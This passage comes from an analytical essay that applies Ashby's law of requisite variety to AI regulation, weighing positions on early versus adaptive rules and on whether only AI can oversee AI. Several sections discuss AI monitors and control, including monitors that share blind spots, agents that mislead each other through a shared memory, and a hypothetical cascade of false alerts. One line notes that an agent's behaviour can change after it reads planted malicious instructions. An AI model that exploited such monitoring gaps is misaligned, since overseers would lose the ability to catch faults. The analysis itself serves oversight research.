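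Step 3 leaves out disturbances, as do several of the restatements of the law discussed earlier. Step 4 is a bigger problem because Ashby counted responses, not rules. Ten codes that all forbid experiments on soldiers without their consent contain ten rules but provide only one response. Step 4 also makes the second remedy in step 5 hard to understand. In the proposal, limiting complexity includes streamlining the rules as well as the technology, but if rules are the regulator's variety, step 3 implies that fewer rules should mean less control.

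This application of Ashby's law is a conflation. The proposal's own account of what happens when rules accumulate supports it better than the law does. The rules contradict each other, compliance becomes expensive, and people can't tell which rule takes precedence. These problems are good reasons for regulators to coordinate, whether or not Ashby's law applies.

The third remedy is to use general principles. The proposal's example is the Martens Clause in the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare, which keeps people under the protection of the "laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. This one sentence therefore covers every weapon that nobody had thought of in 1899. Somebody still has to decide what humanity requires for a particular weapon, so the clause leaves distinguishing cases to people who, unlike the drafters, can examine the weapon.

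The opposite advice comes largely from AEI fellow Bronwyn Howell. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, separates risk, where people know what might happen, from uncertainty, where they don't. Howell's op-ed *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic* (2024) applies the same distinction to European and American AI rules, and AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) warns against regulating generative AI as if it were an older kind of AI. Put together, the argument is:

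1. Developers of older AI, which followed explicit rules, could foresee most risks and manage them through more precise engineering.
2. Generative AI has "near-infinite variety", and people use it within social and commercial systems that are also hard to predict.
3. Nobody can therefore list in advance all the harms it might cause.
4. Regulation based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody has foreseen.
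5. Early rules also suppress benefits, and may be aimed at the wrong harms.
6. Governments should therefore resist the rush to regulate, learn from experience, write rules for particular uses, and rely on insurance and other redress when something goes wrong.

Neither the op-ed nor the 2025 article names Ashby's law. "Variety" in step 2 has its ordinary meaning, and it is meant to support step 3 but doesn't do so very well. A piano can produce a practically unlimited number of tunes, and a town council can't predict which ones its residents will play. But if the council only wants people to be able to sleep, it can ban piano playing after eleven at night, whatever the tune.

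Step 4 has a similar gap, because a precaution can work against causes that nobody foresaw. Watertight compartments limit flooding whether a ship hits a rock, an iceberg or something its designer never imagined. A hospital that doesn't connect its chatbot to the drug pumps protects patients from any wrong command the chatbot might send to the pumps. Step 4 is more convincing when the type of harm is unknown, because nobody can say what the precaution should protect.

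For step 5, AEI uses the British Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1896. AEI finds three faults with it: it deprived people of faster travel, it dealt with a danger more typical of runaway horses, and it led pedestrians to expect slow vehicles, so more of them were hurt once the flags were gone. The last fault would be the most serious, but AEI gives no accident figures to support the claim.

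People objected to the walking-pace limit because they wanted to go faster, so the first fault didn't come from the rule being too simple. The limit was close to a uniform response to the dangers of speed, since it worked for any kind of engine. One unpopular law can't establish that early regulation usually does more harm than good, but it does show how a safety rule can fail when its drafters overlook a second essential variable.

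In their interview *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss some evidence that waiting is safe. Howell cites a Stanford report that counted 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI that year. But the count leaves out unreported harms, and a low incident rate in one year is weak evidence about rare disasters or later, more capable systems.

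The two arguments have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Howell's rules for particular uses would give regulators more distinct responses, which is also the first remedy of cybernetic governance. The main disagreement is about when to act and who should bear the risk of mistakes. Ashby's law has no bearing on how that risk should be shared. Howell suggests in the interview that society might take on some of it, since society will share the benefits, instead of leaving all of it to developers.

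### What counts as a legal response

A legal regulator's responses to a particular system or incident might include leaving the company alone, asking for information, ordering a correction, imposing a fine or stopping sales. A statute authorises some of these responses and specifies when officials should use them. In terms of Ashby's table, the statute determines which columns exist and contains part of the plan for choosing among them.

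The length of a statute is therefore a poor measure of the variety it gives officials. Suppose a 300-page act describes 10,000 kinds of faulty software and prescribes the same penalty for all of them. Officials then have two responses, imposing the penalty or doing nothing. A one-sentence act that lets them order any change they consider necessary gives them as many responses as there are possible changes. Legislators may still prefer the long act because companies can know in advance what is illegal and officials have less room for arbitrary decisions.

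Even counting a regulator's responses can mislead, because many of them may have the same effect. A regulator that can impose a fine of any whole number of euros up to €10 million has about ten million responses, or 23 bits. Suppose a company's chatbot gives patients the wrong doses, and the company will repair it only if the fine exceeds €2 million. Every fine of €2 million or less leaves the fault in place and every larger fine gets it repaired, so the regulator has only two responses that differ in their effect on patient safety.

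A single prohibition can likewise cover many cases. The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of AI that manipulate people's behaviour. Howell objects that such bans deal only with outcomes people have already identified. That is fair, but a ban on an outcome also covers methods of producing it that nobody has invented yet. If companies obey the ban, the regulator doesn't have to respond to those methods.

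If companies break a rule against manipulation, somebody has to detect the violations, and variety can become a problem again. A thousand methods of manipulation might require a thousand different tests, or they might all produce the same suspicious pattern of payments, so that one test is enough. The number of methods alone doesn't determine how many tests are needed, so somebody would have to investigate the methods themselves.

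### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks. Suppose there are 1,000 such models, all with different inner workings, and the only essential variable is whether a model is on sale in the EU. The same order, if it works, would take any of them off sale. In the notation used earlier, r is 1,000, k is 1,000 and a is 1, so r/(ka) is 1. The Commission therefore needs only one response, and it doesn't have to know how any of the models work.

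This uniform response gives up whatever good the models were doing. As in the earlier shutdown example, keeping the benefits requires a second response (leaving a model on sale) and a way to tell the models apart. If 50 of the 1,000 models are too dangerous to sell, sorting all 1,000 correctly takes an average of 0.29 bits of information per model, or about 286 bits in total. That is much less information than a photograph contains, and vastly less than a single model contains.

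Those 286 bits may still take a lot of work to obtain. Testing one model could take months, and AEI points out that even developers can't explain how their systems arrive at certain outputs. AI's inner complexity makes a decision between two options harder to get right, but it doesn't increase the number of responses the Commission needs.

This also makes Howell's worry about losing good products more precise. Suppose the Commission's test catches 45 of the 50 dangerous models and wrongly condemns 38 (4 per cent) of the 950 others. The Commission then withdraws 83 models, 46 per cent of them by mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 45 would have done and how much good the 38 would have done. Most people would accept the loss if the 45 could have helped someone start an epidemic, but if the 45 would only have given bad restaurant recommendations, the Commission should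 have left them alone.

Whether a model is on sale in the EU is also only a proxy for whether it can do harm there. If a developer has let anyone download a model, a withdrawal order doesn't delete the copies people already have. As Pethokoukis and Howell discuss, developers of open-source models don't necessarily control who uses them later. An order could therefore stop harm from a very complex model that runs only on its owner's computers, but fail to stop harm from a much simpler one that thousands of people have copied.

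### Risks that differ by sector

Other regulatory tasks do need many distinct responses. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider heterogeneity a core challenge in regulating AI, which generative models make worse because a single model can perform many functions. According to Howell, for example, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses draws on product safety law for toys, farm vehicles, aircraft and railways, and adds areas such as education and employment.

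Suppose companies build the same language model into four products:

| Use | What goes wrong | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | It encourages a child to play with matches | Block the subject |
| Train control | It misreads a signal | Stop the train |
| Exam marking | It fails a good essay | Have a teacher mark the essay again |
| Recruitment | It rejects applicants for being over fifty | Reassess them without using age |

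Each remedy helps with only one problem; stopping the train, for example, does nothing for the applicants. Each response therefore produces an acceptable outcome in only one row, so k and a are both 1 and the regulator needs four responses. This follows from Ashby's law and the facts in the table, and it would still follow if four human employees had made the mistakes. If the products didn't have to remain useful, a ban on all four would be enough.

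The AI statute still doesn't have to be complicated. The four responses could come from four authorities that already regulate toys, railways, schools and employers, and the statute could require each of them, in one sentence, to treat AI like any other equipment in its sector. Whether the authorities have enough staff and technical knowledge is a separate and probably more pressing question.

The law of requisite variety has some force in one case from the history of the AI Act. Schrepel (2026) recounts in *Adaptive Regulation* that the 2021 draft assigned AI systems to risk categories according to their intended purpose. This stopped working after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the same model could help with a medical diagnosis, which counts as high-risk, or write a story, which doesn't.

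A regulator who knows only the model's name can't treat these uses differently, because the name carries no information about the use. If diagnosis needs safeguards that would be pointless for stories, no single category for the model will give both uses the right treatment. This follows from the information form of Ashby's law.

The EU's solution was partly to make fewer distinctions. Schrepel explains that the European Parliament introduced a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with obligations that apply above a threshold of computing power, whatever the model's intended use. The Act as a whole grew more elaborate, but a threshold is a simple test. It suits duties that make sense for every large model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, but it can't replace the separate treatment of trains and exams.

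### Davies's three options

What should a regulator do if it really does have too few responses? Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, offers three options. Dan Davies, who writes about management and cybernetics, is sketching a theory of history and doesn't discuss AI regulation. He restates Ashby's law as a requirement for the controller to be "at least as complex as the system", and asks what happens when the system grows more complicated. His options carry over to AI fairly easily:

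| Davies's option | What it changes in Ashby's table | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make yourself smarter | Adds columns, or improves knowledge of which row has come up | Hire inspectors who understand railways as well as software |
| Make the system simpler | Removes rows | Keep language models out of train control |
| Stop controlling at that level of detail | Treats more outcomes as acceptable, or as the same | Set a maximum error rate and let companies choose how to meet it |

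They are close to the three remedies of cybernetic governance. Davies's use of "complex" for "varied" doesn't undermine them, because each corresponds to a real change in the table. "Smarter" needs some care, though, because a year of training will help an official with two available responses choose between them better, but it won't add a third. If neither response works, the official needs new powers.

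Davies thinks the first option may be impossible, and that many people who claim to be taking it are really taking the third. His example is an owner who hires professional managers and delegates to them. The owner gives up control of the details, but the managers take it over, so the organization as a whole has more responses available. An error-rate rule does the same for a regulator by putting the company's engineers to work on the problem. The regulator then has to check the result, because the engineers work for the company.

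Howell's preference for insurance is a version of the third option. A rule that whoever causes a loss must pay for it doesn't have to list the ways AI can cause losses. If a faulty program costs someone €5,000, a payment of €5,000 restores their finances whether the program was trading shares or booking flights. Compensation can therefore be a nearly uniform response to financial losses. Having to pay also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that regulators have missed.

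Insurance works well for a wide variety of moderate harms but badly for a single catastrophic one. Money doesn't bring back the dead, and a company or insurer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than all its assets. The threat of having to pay also weakens beyond that point, because a company that would be bankrupt either way has no further financial reason to prevent a still larger disaster.

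In the interview with Pethokoukis, Howell also suggests learning from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom drew on Ashby's law in their work on self-governance. The analogy with AI is attractive because the people who use a system often notice its faults first. It is weaker where the people at risk don't use the system and have no part in making the rules.

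Davies adds that the three options aren't entirely a matter of choice. He writes that Ashby's law will operate anyway and bring the variety of the system and the variety of the regulator into equilibrium, in a nice way or a nasty way. He compares this with Thomas Piketty's argument that the return on capital can't exceed economic growth for ever.

Ashby's theorem implies no such tendency. If a regulator has too few responses, the outcomes vary more than they otherwise would, and can do so indefinitely. The three-speed fan described earlier never becomes as varied as its cabinet of 1,000 relays, without any harm to the cabinet. The nasty way is a real danger when the uncontrolled outcomes include some that people can't tolerate, such as repeated rail crashes. People would then probably shut the system down, replace the regulator or learn to live with more crashes, but predicting which would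 require politics and economics.

### Arguments that rest on complexity science

Some of the best arguments for adaptive AI regulation don't use Ashby's law. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), which never cites Ashby, treats AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and small causes can have large effects. It argues from particular mechanisms, above all cascades, in which a failure in one network spreads to others. For example, a power cut can disable the internet, which can then cause further power cuts. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly affect every product built on it.

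This gives Kolt and colleagues a reason to regulate early that Howell's argument doesn't rebut. Suppose a fault starts in one system and the number of affected systems doubles every week. A regulator who acts after three weeks has 8 systems to repair, and one who waits ten weeks for better evidence has 1,024. If an early precaution costs the same amount each week, the seven extra weeks cost only seven times that amount. Kolt and colleagues compare early regulation to pandemic lockdowns, which do the most good when the least information is available.

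Howell, like Kolt and colleagues, starts from the fact that nobody can predict what AI will do. The crux of their disagreement is whether harm spreads faster than people can learn from it. If a homework assistant makes odd mistakes, teachers can find them one at a time, and waiting does little harm. But an AI agent with access to a stock exchange could cause harm that spreads before anyone can learn from it. Kolt and colleagues treat the degree of connection to other systems as a central consideration, and think AI in closed settings probably poses less severe risks. Their evidence comes largely from outside AI, such as from epidemics and power networks, and they leave testing the idea in specific AI settings to future work.

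Their advice on rules contradicts the slogan that regulation must be as complex as AI. They consider very fine-grained rules "inherently limited", because nobody can anticipate every contingency, and see advantages in open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion. But they think oversight has to work at large scale and that some of it may have to be automatic, which raises the separate question of whether only AI can regulate AI.

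Schrepel also builds on complexity science but does not use Ashby's inequality, and checked eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria for adaptiveness. Most of the laws require some monitoring, and nearly all set dates for review, typically every three to five years. But only the Digital Services Act gives regulators anything like real-time access to data, and the European Commission has a near-monopoly on starting revisions. Schrepel proposes letting others start them too, such as a group of member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population.

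Much of this argument rests on the ChatGPT episode. The EU could rewrite the AI Act's categories because it hadn't yet adopted the Act when ChatGPT appeared. If it had, Schrepel argues, the old categories would already have been fixed in law. But a reader can accept that laws need a way to change without accepting any general claim about complexity. Schrepel also warns that "complexity" adds nothing if it just means "it is complicated", and that law shouldn't change as constantly as the systems it regulates, because companies have to be able to plan. A rule that matched every change in AI would therefore be a bad rule, even if someone could write it.

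Another reason to revise rules is that companies respond to them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) asks regulators to anticipate this instead of assuming compliance, and denies that complexity means "regulatory paralysis". For example, once a regulator sets a threshold based on computing power, a developer has a reason to train a model just below it. In Ashby's terms, the regulator then faces a disturbance that wasn't there when it chose the threshold. A more detailed threshold might only give developers more cutoffs to stay just below. Lowering the threshold, or letting officials designate models case by case, could work better.

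*Governance of AI and by AI* (Kleiner, 2026), published in *Global Policy*, makes Ashby's requisite variety one of three design principles for AI governance, along with distributed authority and "reflexive checkpoints". Its framework has two connected feedback loops, an outer one in which society oversees AI and an inner one in which organizations use AI to make decisions.

Requisite variety can't justify distributed authority by itself. One agency with six suitable responses has the same number of responses as six agencies with one each, and it may find them easier to coordinate. Six agencies could still be better if they know more about local conditions, or if mistakes would be too dangerous with one agency making every decision. As a general principle for governing AI, requisite variety is an analogy until someone specifies which disturbances the institutions face and which of those disturbances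 need different responses.

Kleiner also expects democracies to be resilient but fragmented and autocracies to be coherent but brittle, and offers the framework as a baseline for empirical research. Researchers could test this expectation by comparing how several governments handle the same faulty AI model, recording how soon each noticed the fault, what it did, and whether it tried something else when its first response failed.

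## Can only AI regulate AI?

Kolt and colleagues suggest that some oversight of AI may have to be automatic. This is a modest claim, since computers already check much of what other computers do. "Only AI can regulate AI" is a much stronger claim, because it would mean that no combination of people, laws and ordinary software could regulate it.

### Where the slogan comes from

One early version is M. Spencer's *Forbes* article of 2 March 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation May Be Impossible*. Spencer wrote that regulating AI "may be impossible to achieve without better AI, ironically", because people can no longer regulate a world of machines and algorithms whose risks exceed what law, government and companies' own sense of responsibility can handle. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the passage in a long list of statements that people can't control AI, and remarks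 that the list lacks proofs or rigour. Spencer's "without better AI" is milder than the slogan's "only AI", because it treats AI as a tool that human regulators need rather than leaving them out.

Legal scholars have asked related questions. Chesterman (2022) discusses using AI to regulate AI in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, and Torrance and Tomlinson ask in *Governance of the A.I., by the A.I., and for the A.I.* whether humanity can govern AI at all.

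In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a post in Communications of the ACM, the software engineer Rahul Chandel argues that human review is too slow. Chandel's team was expanding a messaging platform that delivered two million notices a second in 47 markets, and every new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance reviews. The post proposes "autonomic governance", in which a system enforces policies on itself and corrects its own violations. A reader objected in the comments that this was like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. In reply, Chandel claimed much less than the title does, saying that the point was "not to let AI govern itself" but to build AI that has to follow human rules, and only for routine work such as detecting fraud, with difficult cases going to a person.

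Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, goes further in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, 18 January 2026), urging companies to "let AI govern AI". He argues that AI systems make millions of decisions a second, that nobody can read the records of a workflow with hundreds of steps, and that failures such as flash crashes spread before anyone notices. Under his proposal, people still set the rules and thresholds, no system monitors itself, and people can inspect and reverse what the monitors do. The article supports its claim that nothing else will work mostly with familiar kinds of accident, and it doesn't compare AI monitors with other ways of preventing them.

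Chandel, Kazim and the passage from Spencer do not mention Ashby's law. Kazim comes closest, remarking on AI's "effectively infinite output", but the argument depends on speed and scale. Jang's *We can't regulate AI* describes futurists who give another reason, that AI will be free of human imperfections, but this reason doesn't involve variety.

### The nearest thing to a derivation

Nobody appears to have published an argument that goes from Ashby's law to the conclusion that only AI can regulate AI. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, come closest. They write about companies that run large numbers of AI agents, and they use the law to argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their first formula is

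H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system (not the outcomes, as in the earlier formulas). They present this as a condition that oversight has to meet, but all oversight meets it. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents and their overseers, which can never exceed the entropy of either. If the overseer is asleep and does nothing, both sides are zero and the condition holds. Ashby's own inequality has the outcomes on the left, and without them the formula can't tell good oversight from bad.

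Their second formula is more useful:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the factor by which tools and good organization multiply the variety that people can handle. This condition can fail, and Telukunta and colleagues expect it to, because the number of combinations of actions grows very quickly as a company adds agents and tools. But combinations matter only if they need different responses. Ten agents with twenty possible actions each have about ten trillion combinations, but if the only danger is overspending, one spending limit deals with all of them.

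Even if the second formula is correct, it doesn't show that only AI can regulate AI. AI-assisted supervision raises G, but so do tiered escalation and sending only exceptions to people. A company can also reduce V(agents) by restricting which tools each agent may use. Telukunta and colleagues think any remaining gap should block deployment, which is a way to regulate AI without using AI.

Their experience does support the premise that oversight can become a bottleneck. On the platforms they describe, automatic deployment removed the delay in releasing new agents, and how fast people could build up oversight then limited further growth. This is testimony from a few large companies, without published measurements. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which also applies Ashby's law to AI agents, is more careful about what such an argument can establish, calling its own use of the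 law "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

### Testing the argument

If somebody did set out to derive the slogan from the law, the argument would probably look like this:

1. AI systems produce an enormous variety of behaviour.
2. A regulator needs at least as much variety as the thing it regulates.
3. Only AI has that much variety.
4. Therefore only AI can regulate AI.

Step 2 is a loose version of the law that omits the no-repeat condition and the essential variables, so the argument fails as it stands. Part of it is easy to repair. Suppose AI systems in some job cause disturbances that need more distinct and timely responses than the people in charge can give. Ashby's law then implies that some outcomes will be unacceptable unless something adds responses or reduces the disturbances, but it doesn't imply that this has to be AI.

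For example, suppose an online grocer's AI agents place 240 orders an hour with suppliers. The agents are so bad that every order contains one of eight equally likely mistakes, and each mistake needs its own correction. Correcting everything takes 3 bits per order, or 720 bits an hour. One employee can correct 60 orders an hour, which is 180 bits, so one employee isn't enough. The grocer has several remedies:

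| Remedy | What happens each hour |
|---|---|
| More staff | Four employees correct 60 orders each |
| Ordinary software | A program checks orders against the price list and stock records and corrects six of the eight mistakes, leaving 60 orders for one employee |
| A rate limit | The agents place only 60 orders, and one employee corrects them all |
| A ban | People place the orders |
| An AI reviewer | A second AI system corrects the orders |

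All five are compatible with the law, and four of them use no additional AI. Some of the systems that Chandel describes as AI governing itself also belong in the row for ordinary software. One is a set of cryptographic checks that stop an algorithm from being deployed in a country whose rules it doesn't meet. People wrote those rules, and the program only applies them.

One objection is that some of these remedies defeat the purpose of using AI. Holistic AI's *AI Governance* dismisses human approval partly because waiting for it can slow a system "to the point of uselessness". This may well be true of a particular system, but it concerns how useful the system remains, not whether people can regulate it. If the grocer decided that 240 orders an hour had to go through, speed would become a second essential variable and the rate limit would be ruled out, but the grocer could still add staff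 or use ordinary software. And if an AI system could cause a serious accident, making it too slow to be useful might be better than letting it act without approval.

More staff won't always help either. Four employees can correct four times as many orders as one, but they can't react any faster. If an agent's payment goes through in a millisecond, even a thousand employees will be too late to stop it. They could reverse it afterwards if the bank allows that, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some of an agent's actions may be irreversible, and that emergency off-switches might not work well on agents. A simple precaution is to delay the action. If every payment above €10,000 is held for a day before it leaves the account, reviewers don't have to react quickly, though there must still be enough of them to check each day's payments.

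In some cases, AI is probably the only practical way to regulate AI. Suppose a million students use a chatbot as a tutor, and its replies have to appear within a second or two. Some replies might encourage a distressed student to stop eating, and the chatbot could do this in many ways, many of them without an alarming word. People couldn't check the replies in time, and a list of banned words would miss most of the dangerous ones. If the operator insists on quick, open-ended conversation, the most plausible safeguard is a language model that checks each reply before the student sees it. The operator could avoid needing one by allowing slower replies or, if distressed students can be identified, by closing the service to them.

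So a narrower version of the slogan is defensible: AI has to be part of the regulator when the disturbances come too fast for people, are too subtle for ordinary software, and come from a service that nobody is willing to slow down or restrict. Engineers would have to establish the first two conditions for each system. The third depends on a choice, and a legislature can choose to restrict a service even if the company running it would not.

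Jang answers the broader slogan by pointing out that the US Congress didn't have to understand steam engines to require, in 1887, that railway fares be "reasonable and just". This is a good reply to the argument that AI is too complicated to regulate, but a weaker one to the argument from speed, since a passenger charged an unfair fare could complain the following week. Jang's other example, live facial recognition in public places, answers that argument better, because if a government bans it and the police obey, there are no rapid decisions to review.

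### More AI without more variety

Step 3 assumes that AI regulators add variety that people lack. They sometimes do, but they can also add none.

Suppose a company uses a thousand copies of one model to check whether an agent's next action is safe. Each copy can answer "allow" or "block". If they all read the same information and always answer alike, the only possible results are a thousand votes to allow or a thousand to block, so together they have a variety of 1 bit, the same as one copy. If one copy fails to recognize a type of fraud, the other 999 will too.

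Safety can depend heavily on whether monitors make independent errors. Suppose each monitor misses one dangerous action in ten. Three monitors with independent errors will all miss the same action only one time in a thousand, while a thousand monitors that always agree will all miss it one time in ten.

A thousand copies of a model, each watching a different agent, can still give a thousand different answers at once, which a few human reviewers can't do. If the model sometimes catches a danger and sometimes misses it, copies can also correct each other's random errors, but they can't correct a blind spot that they all share.

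Telukunta and colleagues ran into this problem in their own research. They had a language model classify published reports of AI failures, then checked the results by running the same model with a reworded prompt. The agreement was 0.83 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With a model from another provider, it was only 0.643. They therefore treat the higher figure as a sign that the prompt's wording mattered little, not that two independent judges agreed. Agreement alone doesn't reveal shared errors, because two judges who are both right also agree. But switching providers produced disagreements that rewording the prompt had not, mostly about which systems were autonomous enough to include. The framework recommends using different underlying models where a shared failure would be most dangerous.

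Even a very different model can't respond to something it doesn't see. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) applies Ashby's ideas to AI judges, which are language models that assess the work of other models. It reports how well a feedback loop containing a judge performed when the judge saw different amounts of the other model's instruction. The loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of the instruction's constraints, +0.042 when it saw 63 per cent of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from showing the judge about two thirds of the constraints. A second judge with the same restricted view would have lacked the same information.

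Better information helps only if somebody can act on it. *Open Watchbot Transparency*, a working draft, proposes that companies open their AI systems to inspection by publicly designed AI agents, which would report what they find. Companies could join voluntarily, without government enforcement. In Ashby's table, the inspectors would show the public which row (the disturbance) had occurred, but they wouldn't add a column (a possible response). If a company ignored a bad report, someone else would need the power to fine it, or customers would need another company to switch to.

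A regulator can also have all the right responses and assign them wrongly. The grocer might buy an AI reviewer that recognizes all eight mistakes and has all eight corrections, but applies the second correction to the first mistake, the third to the second, and so on, because somebody misnumbered the list. The reviewer would have 3 bits of variety, and its responses would contain complete information about the mistakes, but every order would still be wrong. One human who fixed the numbering would help more than any number of extra reviewers with the same list.

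Another difficulty with the slogan is that the regulators are AI too. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that if people have trouble controlling an AI they switch on, an AI will have the same trouble with a more powerful AI it switches on. A similar point applies to variety. By step 2, people have too little variety to regulate an AI system. If an AI regulator has enough variety to match that system, by the same step people can't regulate the regulator. Kazim's human managers, who set rules for the AI overseers, would be no better off than if they set rules for the original agents.

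One reasonable answer is that people can control the overseer without matching its variety, for example by giving it a narrow job and testing how well it does it. That is how Ashby's householder could control hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second by choosing a stabilizer from a catalogue. But accepting this answer means rejecting step 2, because if people can control one AI system without matching its variety, the size of an AI system's variety can't by itself put it beyond human control. The overseer may be easier to control for other reasons, such as having fewer powers than the agents it watches.

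An overseer can also create new disturbances. Yampolskiy warns that safety mechanisms often give attackers more targets and make the system larger. A monitor that can stop every train in a country protects passengers from a faulty control system, but a hacker who breaks into it can also stop every train.

### AI overseers in practice

Experiments on groups of AI agents give some reason to doubt that the agents will fail independently. Telukunta and colleagues cite work in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents repeatedly played coordination games, where players do well by making the same choice. The groups developed shared conventions, and also collective biases that no single agent had, so testing each agent alone would not have revealed them.

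Players in a coordination game have a reason to agree, but an overseer's task is to find faults, and it may gain nothing by agreeing with anyone. AI overseers therefore won't necessarily develop a common bias just because a company runs many of them. The risk is greater if they read each other's verdicts, or if agents police each other while doing the same work. If a company relies on 200 such agents for independent checks, contact between them could remove much of that independence. Researchers could test this by letting some overseers see each other's verdicts, keeping others apart, and comparing how many planted faults each group misses.

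Agents can also mislead each other through a shared memory. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that combines kinds of failure that have occurred separately. One agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records that conclusion in the shared memory. Other agents then lock accounts and quarantine devices, and the human reviewers receive thousands of alerts that each look plausible. An AI reviewer that relied on the same memory would probably accept the alerts too, but one that checked the original login record might not.

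AI companies already use AI to monitor AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. The team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. As of December, these tools formed the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

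A monitor with its own source of information could distinguish cases that a thousand copies of a monitor reading the same output can't. Two agents might write the same harmless-looking line of code, one to fix a fault and the other to hide one. A monitor that reads only the code has to treat them alike, while one that reads the models' internal activity might tell them apart, though the example doesn't show how often it would succeed. A company that uses AI monitors also needs protections that work when the monitor is wrong, such as denying an agent access to systems it doesn't need. Telukunta and colleagues found that other protections, such as procedures for overriding agents and undoing their actions, kept their value only when people regularly tested them with deliberate faults.

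## Can periodic audits and human reviewers keep up with AI agents?

Even with AI monitors, auditors still examine a company's agents periodically, and reviewers still approve or reject particular actions. Several writers use Ashby's law to argue that people are too slow for either job. Their arguments are closer to the law than the slogans about complexity are, because they concern how many distinct responses a regulator can give in a certain time. Ashby proved that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how well it can regulate, and people transmit information slowly.

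### Audits as the only safeguard

Jeroen Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a single audit, as a company's only oversight, is "in the wrong class" for a fleet of agents that choose their own course as they work. The audit happens once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen words the law more carefully than most, comparing the regulator's variety with "the variety that must be compensated", which excludes behaviour that needs no response. An appendix grades the paper's claims from A, for established results, to E, and gives the audit claim a C, "defensible inference, contestable". Janssen likewise describes the argument as an application of the law, not a proof.

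The following month, Telukunta and colleagues cited Janssen's paper in the CASE framework and repeated the claim, changing "wrong class" to "wrong variety class". They kept Janssen's condition that the audit is the only mechanism but left out the statement that the argument isn't a proof. Elsewhere they call earlier uses of the law, including Janssen's, qualitative, and present their inequality between human and agent variety as something a company can test. But they admit that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in a working system, so few companies could carry out the test with any precision. Someone who read the audit claim only in the CASE framework would probably think it better established than Janssen does.

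Part of the claim does follow from the law. Suppose an auditor visits in January and an agent leaks a patient's records in March. The auditor's January decisions can't depend on the March leak, so the audit contains no information about it. The entropy form of the law implies that giving the auditor more responses to choose from wouldn't help. The audit will fail if keeping records safe requires a different response to each new event and only the auditor responds.

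But an auditor can act in advance. If the auditor notices that the agent can open patient records it doesn't need, and the company removes that access, this one decision prevents the agent from leaking any of those records until somebody restores the access. This is a uniform response, so the no-repeat condition fails and a yearly visit may be enough. Similarly, an electrician can inspect a house's wiring every ten years without watching the current, because the wiring stays where it is and a fuse handles sudden surges.

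The right interval between audits depends on how quickly the thing being audited changes. An agent's permissions may stay the same for a year, but its behaviour can change as soon as it reads a document containing malicious instructions. Telukunta and colleagues include periodic audits in their own programme. They recommend assessing a company's controls every quarter and after any major change to the platform, while other safeguards run continuously. The general claim that periodic audits can't keep up with agents rests on analogy until someone specifies which conditions need a new response between audits.

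### What an auditor can learn from a log

Janssen's main argument is about the records that auditors and reviewers read. It applies no matter how often they read them, and it doesn't depend on Ashby's law.

Janssen gives the example of an organization with two agents. Agent A may read confidential documents about a deal, and agent B may send messages to a trading desk. The organization permits both actions, and a breach occurs only if something that A read ends up in B's message. An ordinary log records that A opened a file and B sent a message, when they did so, and that both actions were allowed. This log is the same whether or not B's message contained confidential information. To establish a breach, the record also has to include the legally relevant classifications of the file and the recipient, and show where the content of the message came from.

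In Ashby's table, the leak and the harmless coincidence are separate rows, but they produce the same log, so anyone who relies on the log alone has to treat them alike. This follows from the information form of the law. Checking the log every second instead of every year wouldn't help. Janssen predicts that companies that collect more logs without adding the missing labels and links will gain less and less from the extra logs.

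Janssen's July paper sets out an experiment to test this but has no results. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would use a plain log, the second a log that also shows where information came from, and the third a log that adds legal labels to that. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions such as whether the secret got out, the theory would be wrong or trivial.

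A good record is only one part of regulation. According to Janssen, a legal condition can serve as an essential variable only if someone can measure it, there is a channel for reporting it, a rule connects the report to a decision, and someone can intervene. An auditor who discovers a leak but cannot stop the next one meets only the first two of these requirements.

### Can people answer fast enough?

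A bolder argument is that people must greatly increase how quickly they can process information or give up control of AI. In the thought experiment behind it, people supervise an advanced AI system that always tells the truth, always recognizes when it is unsure, and then asks them what to do. As the system grows, the questions come faster until people can no longer answer them all, and they lose control even though the system still defers to them.

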